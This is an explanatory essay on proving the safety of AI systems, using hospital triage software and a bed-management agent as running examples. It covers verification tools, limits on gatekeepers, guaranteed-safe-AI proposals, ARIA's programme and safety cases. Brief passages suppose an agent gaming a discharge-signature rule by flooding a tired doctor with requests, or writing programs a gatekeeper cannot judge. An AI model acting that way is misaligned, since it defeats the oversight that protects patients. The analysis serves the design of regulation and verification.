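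The property types in the third row carry over well to triage. The oxygen rule is an if-then property. Monotonicity means that when an input moves in one direction, the output never moves the wrong way. For example, if a patient's blood oxygen is lower and all the other readings stay the same, the software should never move the patient down to the low queue. Triage software that uses a few measurements may need a network no bigger than those for ACAS Xu, so proofs about it are a realistic goal. The bed-management agent runs on a language model with many billions of parameters, and nobody can prove anything comparable about the whole system.

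A new version of the competition's format for writing properties, introduced this year, allows some useful comparisons that the format could not express before, because it handles properties that involve several networks, or the same network more than once. A provider could use it to state that, for a given set of inputs, a retrained triage network never puts in the low queue a patient whom the old network would have put in the high queue. Proving this could partly settle whether the old assessment should still apply to the updated system.

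A "proved" verdict is only as reliable as the tool that produced it. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the organisers accept a claim that a property is false only if the tool making it produces a counterexample that works. Some tools also include methods that don't provide proof. One entrant, SobolBox, can report that a property holds after a thorough search for exceptions, but its developer calls these results unsound. Another, NNV, includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

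A subtler problem is that many proofs assume computers use exact numbers, when real computers round them. If the smallest possible *y* were 0.000001, rounding could make it negative on one machine and positive on another. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules on counterexamples this year, but concede that the answer can still depend on numerical details when an output is extremely close to the boundary. A provider can avoid most of this problem by proving that *y* stays above a small positive margin, not just above zero.

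### What researchers have proved about ordinary software

Most of a triage product is ordinary code that reads the patient's record, passes the measurements to a neural network, displays the result and writes the log. Researchers have proved properties of such code for decades, but the work took a great deal of labor. The classic example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's hardware. Verifying it took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

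Anthropic, an AI company, and its partner Theorem used Anthropic's Claude model to write proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code that other programs use. They started from existing "fuzz tests", small programs that feed a library large amounts of random data to see whether it crashes. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the result, Claude proved for 239 of these test programs that, on any input under 64 megabytes, the program would exit normally without:

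- crashing;
- making a memory-safety error, such as writing outside the memory set aside for the data, which attackers often exploit;
- failing an assertion, which is a check that programmers put in the code to catch supposedly impossible situations.

The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never come close to covering them all. The project took a few weeks.

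The proofs apply only to compiled programs for RISC-V processors, running one task at a time under a mathematical model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they do not cover hardware faults or code that a program loads from separate files. They also do not cover parts of a library that the test programs never use.

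Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a machine-checked proof covering everything one x86 program does under Linux.

Comparing weeks with 20 person-years exaggerates the progress a little, because the properties are different. The seL4 team proved that the kernel meets its specification, not only that it avoids crashing. Software that never crashes can still give wrong answers. A triage provider could use a verified library to read patient records and know that no badly formed record would crash it, but the network that processes those records could still send heart attack patients to the low-priority queue.

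But the Anthropic team also proved some stronger properties. OpenNET reports a proof that zlib, code in the Linux kernel that decompresses data, follows the published format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language and proved that it follows a mathematical description of how Python behaves. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both this interpreter and the standard one, and the results matched for 99.95 per cent of them. The remaining cases, around 850, were known oddities. The researchers needed these tests because the proof couldn't show whether the mathematical description matched real Python.

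The proofs run to about 180 million lines, but nobody needs to read them because a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Kleppmann (2025), *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs an ideal job for AI models, since the checker rejects a wrong proof, whoever wrote it, and the model has to try again. Checked proofs have a considerable advantage over a test report, which a regulator can accept only by trusting the people who ran the tests.

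A checker cannot establish whether the property was the right one to prove. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited formal specifications that experts had written and accepted for 161 programming tasks, and found arguable errors in the specifications for 80 of the tasks. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions.

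Proof has also become more practical because the researchers can choose which programs to work on. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of some programs Claude did not find a proof for, and Claude fixed bugs in others before proving anything about them. A law requiring a proof for every safe program, whoever wrote it, would face a more basic difficulty.

### No rulebook can certify every safe program

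Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers whether a gatekeeper that decides which of an AI assistant's programs may run could certify all the safe ones and none of the unsafe ones. The gatekeeper's rulebook can be any finite length, but whenever the gatekeeper declares a program safe, it must provide a certificate that a machine can check in a finite time. Suppose, for example, that the hospital's bed-management agent writes the programs, and that a program is safe if it never discharges a patient without a doctor's approval.

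It could not, and the reason goes back to Alan Turing:

1. Take any program *M*. Write a new program that runs *M* privately and, if *M* ever finishes, discharges a patient without approval.
2. The new program is safe exactly when *M* never finishes.
3. A perfect rulebook would therefore provide a certificate for every *M* that runs forever.
4. Anyone could then find out whether a given *M* finishes, by running it and searching for a certificate at the same time. One of the two would eventually succeed.
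5. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this question for every program, so a perfect rulebook cannot exist.

Pérez-Acle gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, an old and unsettled claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Imagine a program that checks the even numbers one after another and discharges a patient if it finds an exception. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. It would pass any test anyone has had time to run, but certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture.

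An inspector who watches an unsafe program for long enough will see it break the rule, but watching a safe program for a year doesn't prove that it will follow the rule the next day. For some other rules, watching may not confirm either a violation or compliance. Suppose a hospital program must produce the same report whatever a patient's HIV status. If the report for one status is shorter so far than the report for the other, the program may have leaked the patient's status, or the rest of the shorter report may just be slow to appear.

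However long a rulebook is, if it never certifies an unsafe program, it also fails to certify some safe one. For any such rulebook, we can write a program that contains a copy of it, searches it for a certificate of the program's own safety, and breaks the safety rule if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would find the certificate and break the rule, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. There is therefore no certificate, and the program searches forever without breaking the rule. It is a safe program that the rulebook does not certify, and it is only slightly longer than the rulebook. Adding a special entry for it produces a new rulebook, and the same construction then gives a new safe program that the new rulebook does not certify.

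Checking becomes possible if every program has a time limit, because the gatekeeper can run the program until time is up. But Pérez-Acle proves that any gatekeeper that is always right must take nearly the whole limit on some programs. Checking an agent that works for a year could therefore take nearly a year.

These results concern the worst case. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty is not typical and comes from programs built to cause it. This is reassuring for ordinary products, but less so for a capable AI agent that might have a reason to write a program the gatekeeper cannot judge.

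### Complex behaviour and provability

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a similar-sounding conclusion about single actions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity. Hasan treats each case (an input, an output and the policy that applies) as a string of digits, and proves that for any fixed, sound proof system there is a level *n* such that the system can never prove, for any case, the statement "this case complies with the policy and has complexity above *n*".

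The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large *n*. Then a program could go through all proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves such a statement, and print the case it describes. The program needs to contain only the rules of proof and the number *n*, so for large *n* its length is much less than *n*. The case it prints therefore has complexity below *n*, which contradicts the proved statement.

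From this, Hasan concludes that a fixed system must fail to certify some compliant cases of high complexity, but this claims more than the theorem shows. The unprovable statement says both that a case is compliant and that it is highly complex, and only the part about complexity makes it unprovable. For example, it may be impossible to prove that no short program prints a particular string of a million random digits ending in 4, but anyone can prove that the digits form an even number by looking at the last one. Likewise, if a patient's record contains an oxygen reading of 85 and the software chose the high queue, those two facts prove that it complied with the oxygen rule, however complicated the rest of the record is.

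When a rule covers everything a program might ever do, a fixed proof system fails to verify some behaviour that complies with the rule. This follows from Turing's argument, not from the complexity of individual cases.

### What the theorems do not rule out

Neither result prevents anyone from certifying a particular system. The theorems imply that some safe programs have no certificate, but the triage network need not be one of them. It always stops after a fixed number of calculations. A tool can eventually prove or refute the oxygen rule for a ReLU network of any size, although a large network could take centuries.

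They also don't stop engineers from building systems so that proofs are easy. The triage provider could put one line of ordinary code before the network: if the oxygen reading is below 90, choose the high queue. As long as no later step could change the result, the rule would hold whatever the network does, and a proof would need to cover only that line and the code around it. Limiting what large models can do could likewise make some statements about them provable. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders in industry, government and civil society ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among priorities for AI security. It describes this priority as provable mechanisms that stop specific dangerous actions, such as an AI system sending data out without permission, not proofs about everything a model might do.

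Pérez-Acle makes the related point that gatekeepers need only a checkable list that includes everything they must allow and nothing they must refuse. They can decide as they like about the rest, so they do not have to classify every program correctly. A hospital, for example, could accept only programs written in a restricted language that makes every program easy to check. It would turn away many safe programs, which the agent would have to rewrite.

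Lawmakers or hospitals could also require each action to carry its own proof, as Hasan recommends. Before discharging a patient, the bed-management agent would have to attach a doctor's digital signature naming that patient and that day. A small checking program would confirm the signature and block the discharge if anything was missing. Nobody would need to understand the agent, because the checker would apply the same test whatever the agent was trying to do.

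This does not make anything new provable, although Hasan presents it as a way around the theorem. If a proof system cannot prove that an action is safe, the agent cannot supply a proof in that system. The advantage is that the agent has to find the proof, and the action does not go ahead without one. But this will also block some harmless actions, which could matter in a hospital, where delaying a discharge keeps another patient waiting for the bed. The checker also applies only to the actions it covers, so it would prevent unauthorised discharges but would not stop the agent from repeatedly putting off a patient's scan.

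### Which properties of the triage system can anyone prove?

To prove that triage software catches critically ill patients, someone would have to define exactly which combinations of readings indicate critical illness. If doctors could do that, the hospital could use their definition instead of a trained network. The lack of such a definition limits proof in triage more than Turing's theorem or the size of the network does. The provider can therefore prove how the software responds to readings, but has to test how those responses match real illness.

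The table assumes a small network with a few measurements and a provider willing to design for proof.

| Property | Status | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every patient with a recorded oxygen reading below 90 per cent goes to the high queue | Provable now | It is an if-then rule over a defined region, and one line of ordinary code can enforce it |
| Sensor errors of a stated size do not change the queue for a given past patient | Provable now, if true | It is local robustness, and needs a separate proof for each patient |
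| Lower oxygen never moves a patient to the low queue, other readings being equal | Provable now, if true | It is monotonicity, which existing tools can handle for small networks |
| No patient record under 64 megabytes crashes the code that reads it | Provable now, if true | Anthropic's proofs cover this type of property, under stated assumptions about the computer |
| The software misses fewer than 1 per cent of critically ill patients | Testable only | It depends on who arrives and on doctors' later diagnoses |
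| The miss rate is the same for men and women to within one percentage point | Testable only | It also depends on who arrives, and needs enough critically ill patients of each sex |
| Nurses correct at least half of the software's mistakes | Testable only | It depends on how people behave during a shift |
| Nurses can correctly interpret the result | Not yet stated exactly | Nobody has defined what a correct interpretation would be |
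| No patient waits unreasonably long because of the software | Not yet stated exactly | "Unreasonably" needs a limit for each condition, and "because of" needs a comparison with triage by nurses alone |
| The software is trustworthy | Not yet stated exactly | The main definitions list different properties and do not say how to weigh them |

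## Could a law require proof that an AI system is safe?

A provider can prove how triage software responds to an oxygen reading of 85, but patients' safety also depends on the sensors, the nurses and the illnesses people arrive with. Some researchers want to model those factors mathematically too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Its co-authors include Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, whose other proposals are closer to law.

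### World model, specification, verifier

The guarantee has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification and produces a certificate that other people can audit.

| Part | For the triage system | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
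| World model | How often each illness arrives, how wrong the sensors can be, how quickly nurses respond and how fast untreated patients get worse | An outbreak changes which patients arrive |
| Safety specification | At most 1 critically ill patient in 1,000 waits more than ten minutes | The clock starts at registration, so time spent queuing to register doesn't count |
| Verifier | A program that checks the software against the other two parts | It contains a bug, or cannot find a proof of something true |

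A certificate is useful because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Discovering that 8,051 is not a prime number takes some work, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can confirm it by multiplying them. Similarly, a regulator could check a long proof by machine without knowing how the provider found it.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to be conservative where it cannot be exact. They also want the specification to reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation, so the triage provider would not choose the 1 in 1,000 figure itself.

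"Guarantee" can mean three things here. The strongest kind is a proof that the system meets the specification for every input, assuming the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation or, failing that, an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation. A law that demanded a "guarantee" without specifying which kind would let providers choose the weakest.

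For example, suppose the specification requires every patient whose true blood oxygen is below 90 per cent to go to the high queue, and the world model assumes that sensors are never wrong by more than two points. If the software sends everyone with a reading below 92 to the high queue, it meets the specification, because a patient whose true level is below 90 must have a reading below 92.

The proof is correct, but finger sensors tend to read too high on people with darker skin. If a sensor reads four points too high, a patient with a true level of 89 gets a reading of 93 and joins the low queue. The error is in the assumption about sensors, which the verifier did not check.

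Doubt about the world model can easily matter more than the number on the certificate. Suppose the certificate limits the risk of some harm to 1 in 1,000, but a regulator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the world model is badly wrong. In the worst case, a wrong model means that the harm is certain, so the regulator can conclude only that:

Risk ≤ 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.051

That is about 1 in 20. A certificate ten times as strict would hardly change the result.

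Dalrymple and colleagues know that their guarantees depend on a model, but they think that testing alone is worse. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later helped to reduce the rate to less than 0.4 per cent a decade. The bridge example is a good argument for mathematical models but a weaker one for proof, because bridge engineers mostly deal with uncertainty by adding safety margins.

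### Who must show what

A burden of proof sets who has to produce the evidence and how strong it has to be. Drug companies must show that a medicine works before they sell it, but regulators accept statistical evidence from clinical trials. Dalrymple and colleagues write that, above some level of risk or capability, "the burden of demonstrating such safety guarantees should be on the systems' developers". The developers' evidence would have to justify high confidence that the system is safe.

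In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed "provably compliant systems", which are machines and programs that come with proof that they meet a formal specification. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in certain places or stop working after a set time. Secure hardware would do much of the enforcement. For instance, a hospital's computers could block a bed-management agent that lacked a valid proof.

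Russell proposes a short list of "red lines", things that an AI system must never do, such as copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or helping terrorists to make biological weapons. The members of the EU expert group who used that term meant uses of AI that Europe should ban. Developers would have to show before release that their systems will not cross Russell's red lines. People who disagree about what makes AI trustworthy could still agree on such a list.

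*Affirmative safety* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, proposes that regulators name categories of risk and set a maximum probability for each. Developers would have to show that they stay below these limits. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Developers could use evidence about a model's outputs, inner workings and training, and about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. Formal proofs would count, but the paper notes that few exist for the most advanced systems.

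| Proposal | What the developer must show | What the regulator receives | What the regulator must judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guaranteed safe AI | The system meets a quantitative specification, given a world model | The model, the specification and a certificate | Whether the model and specification fit the real setting |
| Provably compliant systems | Each machine or program meets a formal specification | Proofs that a computer can check | Whether the specification is right and the hardware genuine |
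| Red lines | The system will never do the listed things | Tests, analysis or proofs | Whether the evidence rules the behaviour out |
| Affirmative safety | Each risk is below a set probability | Several kinds of evidence | Whether the evidence supports the number |

The EU's AI Act also requires providers to show that they comply, but it lets them set their own test thresholds. All four proposals would take away at least some of that choice.

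A numerical limit would be hard to apply. Lawmakers would have to specify which models and what period it covers. If 1 in 100,000 were a yearly limit for each model, then 20 models over ten years could together carry a risk of about 1 in 500. *Affirmative safety* cites nuclear power as a precedent, where designers must show that they expect core damage in a reactor less than once in 10,000 years. Nuclear engineers can estimate this partly from the failure records of pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable records for disasters caused by AI, so a developer's estimate would depend heavily on expert judgement, and the regulator would need to be extremely sure of that judgement to rely on a figure as low as 1 in 100,000.

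### Dickson's objection

Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique of these proposals starts from the fact that proofs are about symbols. Engineers formally verified that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars would not fail because of bugs in its internal design, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By the estimates Dickson uses, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

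Dickson's other arguments concern what it would take to prove more than this:

- Most of the serious dangers are too complicated to model. To predict exactly whether a new virus would harm people, one would have to simulate a human body, with its 36 trillion or so cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.
- Even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions. A Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.
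- AI will not solve these problems in time, because modelling the world is harder than finding proofs, and experts have already spent enormous effort on it.
- A proof about a machine does not establish that the machine in front of an inspector is the one in the proof. The inspector would have to examine the hardware, and keep examining it.

Dickson adds that a proof that a drone could never hurt anyone would be worth a lot of money. If such proofs were practical, companies would already have some, but Dickson finds none for any engineered system deployed in the physical world.

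Whether that last claim is true depends on what counts as a guarantee. In the 1990s, engineers proved properties of the safety-critical software for the driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, cites an American project in which verified components on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attack by testers. But these proofs covered software, and the passengers' safety also depended on brakes and sensors. Nobody has an unconditional guarantee about a complex system in the physical world, and Dickson is right to object when advocates write as if they could have one.

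Dalrymple and colleagues require less than that, because their definition allows a probability limit that holds relative to a model. Dickson would call this an estimate, and much of the disagreement is about whether the word "guarantee" is misleading. For a regulator, it matters more how anyone would find out that the model was wrong. Ammann's plan includes monitoring that compares events with the model's predictions. In the emergency department, this monitoring could raise an alarm when the sensors' errors exceeded two points, but only if someone regularly checked the sensors against blood tests.

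Ammann also shares Dickson's worry about identity. A regulator who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question. Checking this is fairly easy for software, because an inspector can compare digital fingerprints, but much harder for a chip or for a model that the hospital reaches over the internet.

### Omohundro's reply

Omohundro replied that people had the proposal backwards. He and Tegmark meant that if a system does guarantee a property, a formal proof of it exists, and that making the proof explicit has many benefits where it is practical. They were not claiming that formal methods can find rules to guarantee any safety property someone might want.

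Omohundro argues from Gödel's completeness theorem that any safety property a system actually has can be formally proved. This overstates the theorem, which covers only statements that follow logically from a given set of axioms. A system can have a property that doesn't follow from any axioms people have written down. For example, a program that searches for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture may never find one, even if no such axioms imply this. Programs like that are not the kind hospitals buy, however. Engineers who have good grounds for calling an ordinary design safe can usually write those grounds down, and Omohundro advises doing so in a form that a machine can check.

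Omohundro's better argument is that companies often break safety rules that everyone already understands. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, which Omohundro estimates cost $5 billion. The rule that a security update should not crash a computer is clear without a model of the human body. Encoding existing rules precisely and proving that systems follow them would be valuable even if no one ever formalised "harm".

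Another reply in the same discussion is that Dickson's objection addresses a harder task than the one Tegmark and Omohundro proposed. They proposed to prove only that a synthesiser cannot make certain known pathogens, not that any given DNA sequence is harmless. This requires comparing sequences with a list rather than simulating a body, but it would not cover a new pathogen, which would not be on the list.

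### What a self-driving car can prove

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* makes a deliberately narrow case for proofs in the physical world. No one can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash, because another driver can always hit it. But we call people safe drivers if they do not cause crashes, and engineers can express that standard as a set of rules. One such set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which engineers at Mobileye published in 2017.

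Its best-known rule gives the minimum gap behind another car. Let *v*₁ be the speed of the rear car and *v*₂ the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time *t* to react and might accelerate at up to *a* until then. Afterwards it brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. The gap must then be at least:

*d* = *v*₁*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*₁ + *at*)² ÷ 2*b* − *v*₂² ÷ 2*B*

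The first three terms add up to the furthest the rear car can travel before it stops, and the last is the shortest distance in which the front car can stop. If the gap is at least *d*, the rear car will not hit the front one.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with *t* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 5 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The formula gives a gap of 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres. If worn brakes reduce *b* to 3, the car behind needs a gap of about 59 metres. If it still kept a gap of 29 metres, it would be following a rule that engineers had proved safe for better brakes.

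*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* proposes handling such assumptions through ordinary engineering, which can measure how often sensors and brakes fail. A neural network could still drive, while simpler code, proven correct, blocked any command that broke the rules. Even if the network drove poorly, the car could not follow another too closely as long as the sensors and brakes worked as assumed.

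This partly answers Dickson, because it gives a useful, provable rule about a physical system, but it carries over only partly to triage. Traffic law already divides responsibility among drivers, so "did not cause the crash" is a sensible standard for a car. Triage software's whole job is to find the sickest patients. If it follows every rule in its specification and still leaves a heart attack patient in the low-priority queue, it has failed in a way that a car has not when another driver causes a crash.

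### When the specification misses the harm

People can prove only that a system meets a written requirement, and that requirement is usually a proxy for what they want. The hospital requires the bed-management agent to get a doctor's signature for each discharge so that patients aren't sent home too early. But the agent could comply by sending a tired doctor 50 requests at four in the morning, and the doctor would sign most of them without reading them.

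Human organisations do this too. In the 2000s, English hospitals had to ensure that nearly all patients left the emergency department within four hours. Researchers found that a striking number of patients left in the last few minutes before the deadline, often because staff had admitted them to a ward. But an imperfect target can still do good. The economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated that this one reduced deaths.

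The gap between specification and harm grows when a capable system searches for ways to score well. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps are hard to avoid, and suggest using several specifications at once. For example, the discharge rule could be combined with a limit on how many requests the agent may send to one doctor in an hour.

Another remedy is to draw the line between safe and unsafe cautiously. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* suggests accepting many more false alarms than misses, so that a system does only what people are reasonably sure is safe. A DNA synthesiser could refuse everything outside a list of approved sequences, which would stop new pathogens as well as known ones but would also hinder much legitimate research. For triage, the most cautious option is again to send everyone to the high queue.

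Making proofs easier to produce does not by itself narrow this gap. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had a model formalise some of the company's code, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call this good news, but add that a run done entirely by AI does not yet settle whether the code is correct. Someone still has to decide what "correct" means. In 2024, Dickson similarly expected AI to help with finding proofs, but doubted that it would soon help as much with modelling and specification.

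### A ban or a pile of paper

A strict duty to prove safety would ban systems that nobody can prove safe. If lawmakers required a proof that the bed-management agent never harms a patient, no hospital could use it. Some supporters would accept this for the most dangerous systems. They would say that a developer should not release a model unless it can show that the model will not help someone build a biological weapon. That position is coherent, but its supporters should defend it as a ban, with the drawbacks of a ban, and not as a technical standard that diligent companies can meet.

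A strict duty can also push providers towards worse products. Suppose large triage models miss 12 of 400 critically ill patients, and a smaller model, simple enough for a complete proof that it meets its specification, misses 20. A law that allowed only the smaller model would leave eight more critically ill patients in the low-priority queue. Lawmakers can avoid this for individual rules by allowing an unproven model that a few lines of proven code can override.

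If the law defines the duty loosely, the provider can choose what to prove. It could file a flawless proof that its software always produces one of two labels, but that would not protect anyone. Similarly, if the provider controls the world model, it can prove almost anything by assuming that sensors are never wrong and that nurses always notice mistakes. The regulator would therefore have to write or at least approve the specification and decide which assumptions are acceptable.

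Between these extremes, a law could impose duties that cover one well-defined danger and that useful systems can meet. Whether it could require much more depends on progress with world models, which a British programme set out to test.

### What became of ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, with Dalrymple as director. The original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", which ARIA described as AI designed to identify and reduce the safety risks of other AI agents, using world models and mathematical proofs. As of April 2025, nine teams were to work on quantitative safety guarantees under the programme's applications strand, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

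| Strand | Original plan | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | A language and platform for world models, specifications and certificates | Wider scope, with development and testing still under way |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit body to develop the necessary AI | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Applications | Gatekeepers for uses such as energy networks and clinical trials | Eight cybersecurity projects, with £22 million |

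ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives Dalrymple's reasons for the first big change. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was supposed to buy. He had also come to think the competition for the money would probably end with no winner. ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the existing teams could finish their work.

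Dalrymple then became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director and published the revised plan in May 2026. The original programme aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with secure software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives a related reason for the change. Its planners had hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but this turned out to be wrong. A gatekeeper does not help much if people can get the same model without one. A law that required proof would have the same problem, because it would restrain only the developers and users whom the authorities could reach.

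The results so far are mostly foundational. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* showed that at least seven of the 22 theory projects had closed. One applications team, working on pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models. The new projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its list of possible future uses includes health care triage.

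ARIA changed course, but not because it found that guarantees about physical systems were impossible. Still, it has not demonstrated a certified AI system running something as complicated as a power grid or a hospital. Such a demonstration would have answered Dickson, but lawmakers can't yet point to one.

### Duties that lawmakers could impose now

A law could feasibly require a few narrow proofs today. It could require the provider of a bed-management agent to prove that no discharge order leaves the system without a doctor's valid signature, and a triage provider to prove that its system follows the rule about oxygen readings below 90 per cent. It could also require makers of software that reads files from outside the hospital to prove that no file below a stated size can crash the software or corrupt its memory. This last proof would be the most expensive because it covers much more code,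 but Anthropic reports that its recent proofs of this kind also exposed bugs that people had missed for years.

For each duty, the regulator would publish the specification, the permitted assumptions and the name of an approved proof checker. The provider would file the program, its digital fingerprint and the proof. An inspector could run the checker and later compare the fingerprint with the one on the hospital's computer. Every update that affected the property would need a new proof. The rules should also cover cases where a tool can neither prove nor disprove a property, probably by letting the provider put simpler, provable code around the part that caused the difficulty.

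Neither the EU's AI Act nor South Korea's AI Basic Act requires a mathematical proof, though a provider could include one in its technical file. Outside AI, Swiss law on electronic voting requires cryptographic and symbolic proofs that the voting protocol meets its security requirements, such as letting people detect whether anyone has altered the votes.

In 2019 researchers examined the code of a voting system that Swiss Post was preparing to introduce. They found that whoever generated certain numbers in the program could change votes and still produce apparently valid evidence that the count was correct. That evidence was mathematically reliable only if nobody knew a particular relationship between the numbers, and the code did nothing to prevent anyone from knowing it.

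## Can a structured safety argument serve where proof is unavailable?

In several dangerous industries, companies have to write out the whole argument for a system's safety, so that others can see which parts are proofs, which are test results and which are assumptions like the one that undermined Swiss Post's evidence. Engineers call this argument a safety case. The standard definition, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and they have since spread to railways, offshore oil, cars and health care.

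A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence might be a test report, an event log or a mathematical proof. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that the top claim must be about an outcome: that the system is safe enough. It is not enough for a company to claim that its design follows the standards or that it used the best available tests.

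### A short safety case for the triage system

Suppose the top claim is that, with the triage software, one emergency department leaves no larger a share of critically ill patients in the low-priority queue than its nurses did on their own. The hospital could break this into three smaller claims. (The figures are invented.)

| Claim | Evidence | Why it might still be false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. The software alone misses fewer than 5 per cent of critically ill patients | It missed 12 of the department's last 400 | The records may leave out people who gave up waiting and died at home |
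| B. Nurses alone missed more than 5 per cent | Doctors reviewed 600 earlier cases and found 48 misses | That year may have been unusually busy |
| C. Nurses' changes to the software's results do not add misses overall | In a two-month trial, nurses moved 9 critically ill patients up and 2 down | Nurses may have taken more care because they were in a trial |

If A, B and C are all true, the top claim must also be true. Anyone who doubts the top claim has to doubt at least one of A, B and C, and can look directly at the evidence for that claim.

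A critic could also object that the top claim is too narrow, because software could satisfy it by sending most arrivals to the high queue, even if that queue became very long. The hospital would then need a wider top claim and further evidence about waiting times.

### How doubt adds up

Suppose the hospital is 95 per cent confident in each of the three claims. If they are independent, its confidence that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives this rule and a more cautious one that adds up the doubts. Three doubts of 5 per cent add up to 15 per cent, so the hospital can be at least 85 per cent confident that all three claims are true, whether or not they are independent.

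| Claims needed, each held with 95% confidence | Confidence in the whole if independent | Guaranteed minimum | Confidence needed in each claim to guarantee 95% overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 86% | 85% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 99.75% |

The minimum applies in the worst case, where no two claims are ever false together. At the other extreme, all three claims might be false if one set of records is faulty and true otherwise, and confidence in the whole would then be 95 per cent. But a shared weakness lowers confidence in safeguards that back each other up, such as the software and the nurse, because it defeats both.

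*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies both rules to one branch of a safety case for an advanced AI model, using example probabilities. The doubts add up to more than 100 per cent, so the guaranteed minimum is zero, while multiplication gives a small positive number. A minimum of zero means only that the argument guarantees nothing at those levels of confidence, not that the model is dangerous.

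It is also unclear how far to rely on such calculations. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any proposed method would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment. A regulator can still use the calculations to find the claims that most need better evidence, and to question a provider's 95 per cent confidence in a conclusion that depends on twenty weakly supported claims.

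A single percentage also doesn't show whether confidence is low because the evidence is unfavourable or because there is none. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) therefore divides each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. If tests on children gave evenly mixed results, the hospital might record 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If nobody had tested the software on children, it would record 0, 0 and 1. More testing would help in the second case, but in the first the software may need changing.

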